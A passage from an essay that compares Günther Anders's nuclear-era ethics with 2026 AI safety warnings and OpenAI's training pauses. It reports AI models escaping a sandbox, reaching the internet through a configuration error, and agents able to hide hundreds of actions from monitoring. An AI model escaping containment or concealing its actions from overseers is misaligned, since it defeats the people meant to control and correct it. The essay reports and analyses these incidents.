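The attention to their testimony also tends to hide a limit. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor. He revealed that many people who build AI think it could kill everyone, and Hubinger and another team leader, Samuel Marks, confirmed that they believe this. Marks added that senior people tend to worry more. But Anthropic attracts people who are worried about AI, so its staff are a poor sample of the field, and many researchers elsewhere put the risk far lower or at zero. Coxon's sincerity cannot show that Hubinger is right about superintelligence, just as Eatherly's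 could not show that Anders was right about the bomb.

Coxon did what Anders had asked for in his letter to Klaus Eichmann. He looked at where his work was leading and refused to go on. "I thought I can't be part of this anymore," he said. The employees who signed the letter for a managed slowdown came closer to Anders's product strike than most of his readers, since they make the product. But as far as anyone has reported, they went on working. A strike by a few would also leave the least worried people to finish the job, because the most worried would leave first.

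### What the pauses answered

In 2026 OpenAI twice stopped training its most capable models. Anders never saw a nuclear power stop building bombs, even for a week, out of fear of its own work. This looks like the greatest difference between the two cases, though how great depends on what OpenAI was responding to.

OpenAI gave specific reasons for pausing training. It paused in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). It paused again in September after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The company then barred internet access during training, had teams of AI agents try to break out of their enclosures, and repaired the flaws they found, according to the Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

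METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI safety, reported that OpenAI's agents could have used one weakness to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this. The company has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

The date of the September incident is uncertain. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September, while the Press Trust of India had earlier given the 20th. OpenAI announced the pause around the 25th. If the model got out on the 20th, the incident is enough to explain a pause a few days later. If it got out on the 2nd, OpenAI carried on for three weeks and paused only after Coxon, Christiano and Amodei had spoken, which would suggest that their warnings had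 some effect.

Incidents and warnings are hard to separate. The break-ins of the summer helped prompt the warnings, and Coxon called these incidents "warning shots" that made a deal between laboratories more thinkable. Earlier warnings may also have affected how OpenAI reacted to the incidents. Its staff had been hearing for years that a system might one day escape for good, so a small escape meant more to them. A company that thought of its model as ordinary software would probably have closed the hole and continued training the same afternoon.

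Famous people signed the warnings of 2023, but the warnings were not backed by incidents, and no leading laboratory paused. In 2026, when there were incidents, one leading laboratory did pause, but for weeks at a time rather than the six months the letter had requested. Governments made a similarly limited change in 1963, when they moved their nuclear tests underground but kept their bombs.

The conditions under which OpenAI resumed training are the best evidence of why it had paused. Hubinger had said that nobody at Anthropic yet had a plan for aligning a superintelligence. OpenAI did not claim to have found one either, but it closed the holes it knew of and resumed training on 1 October.
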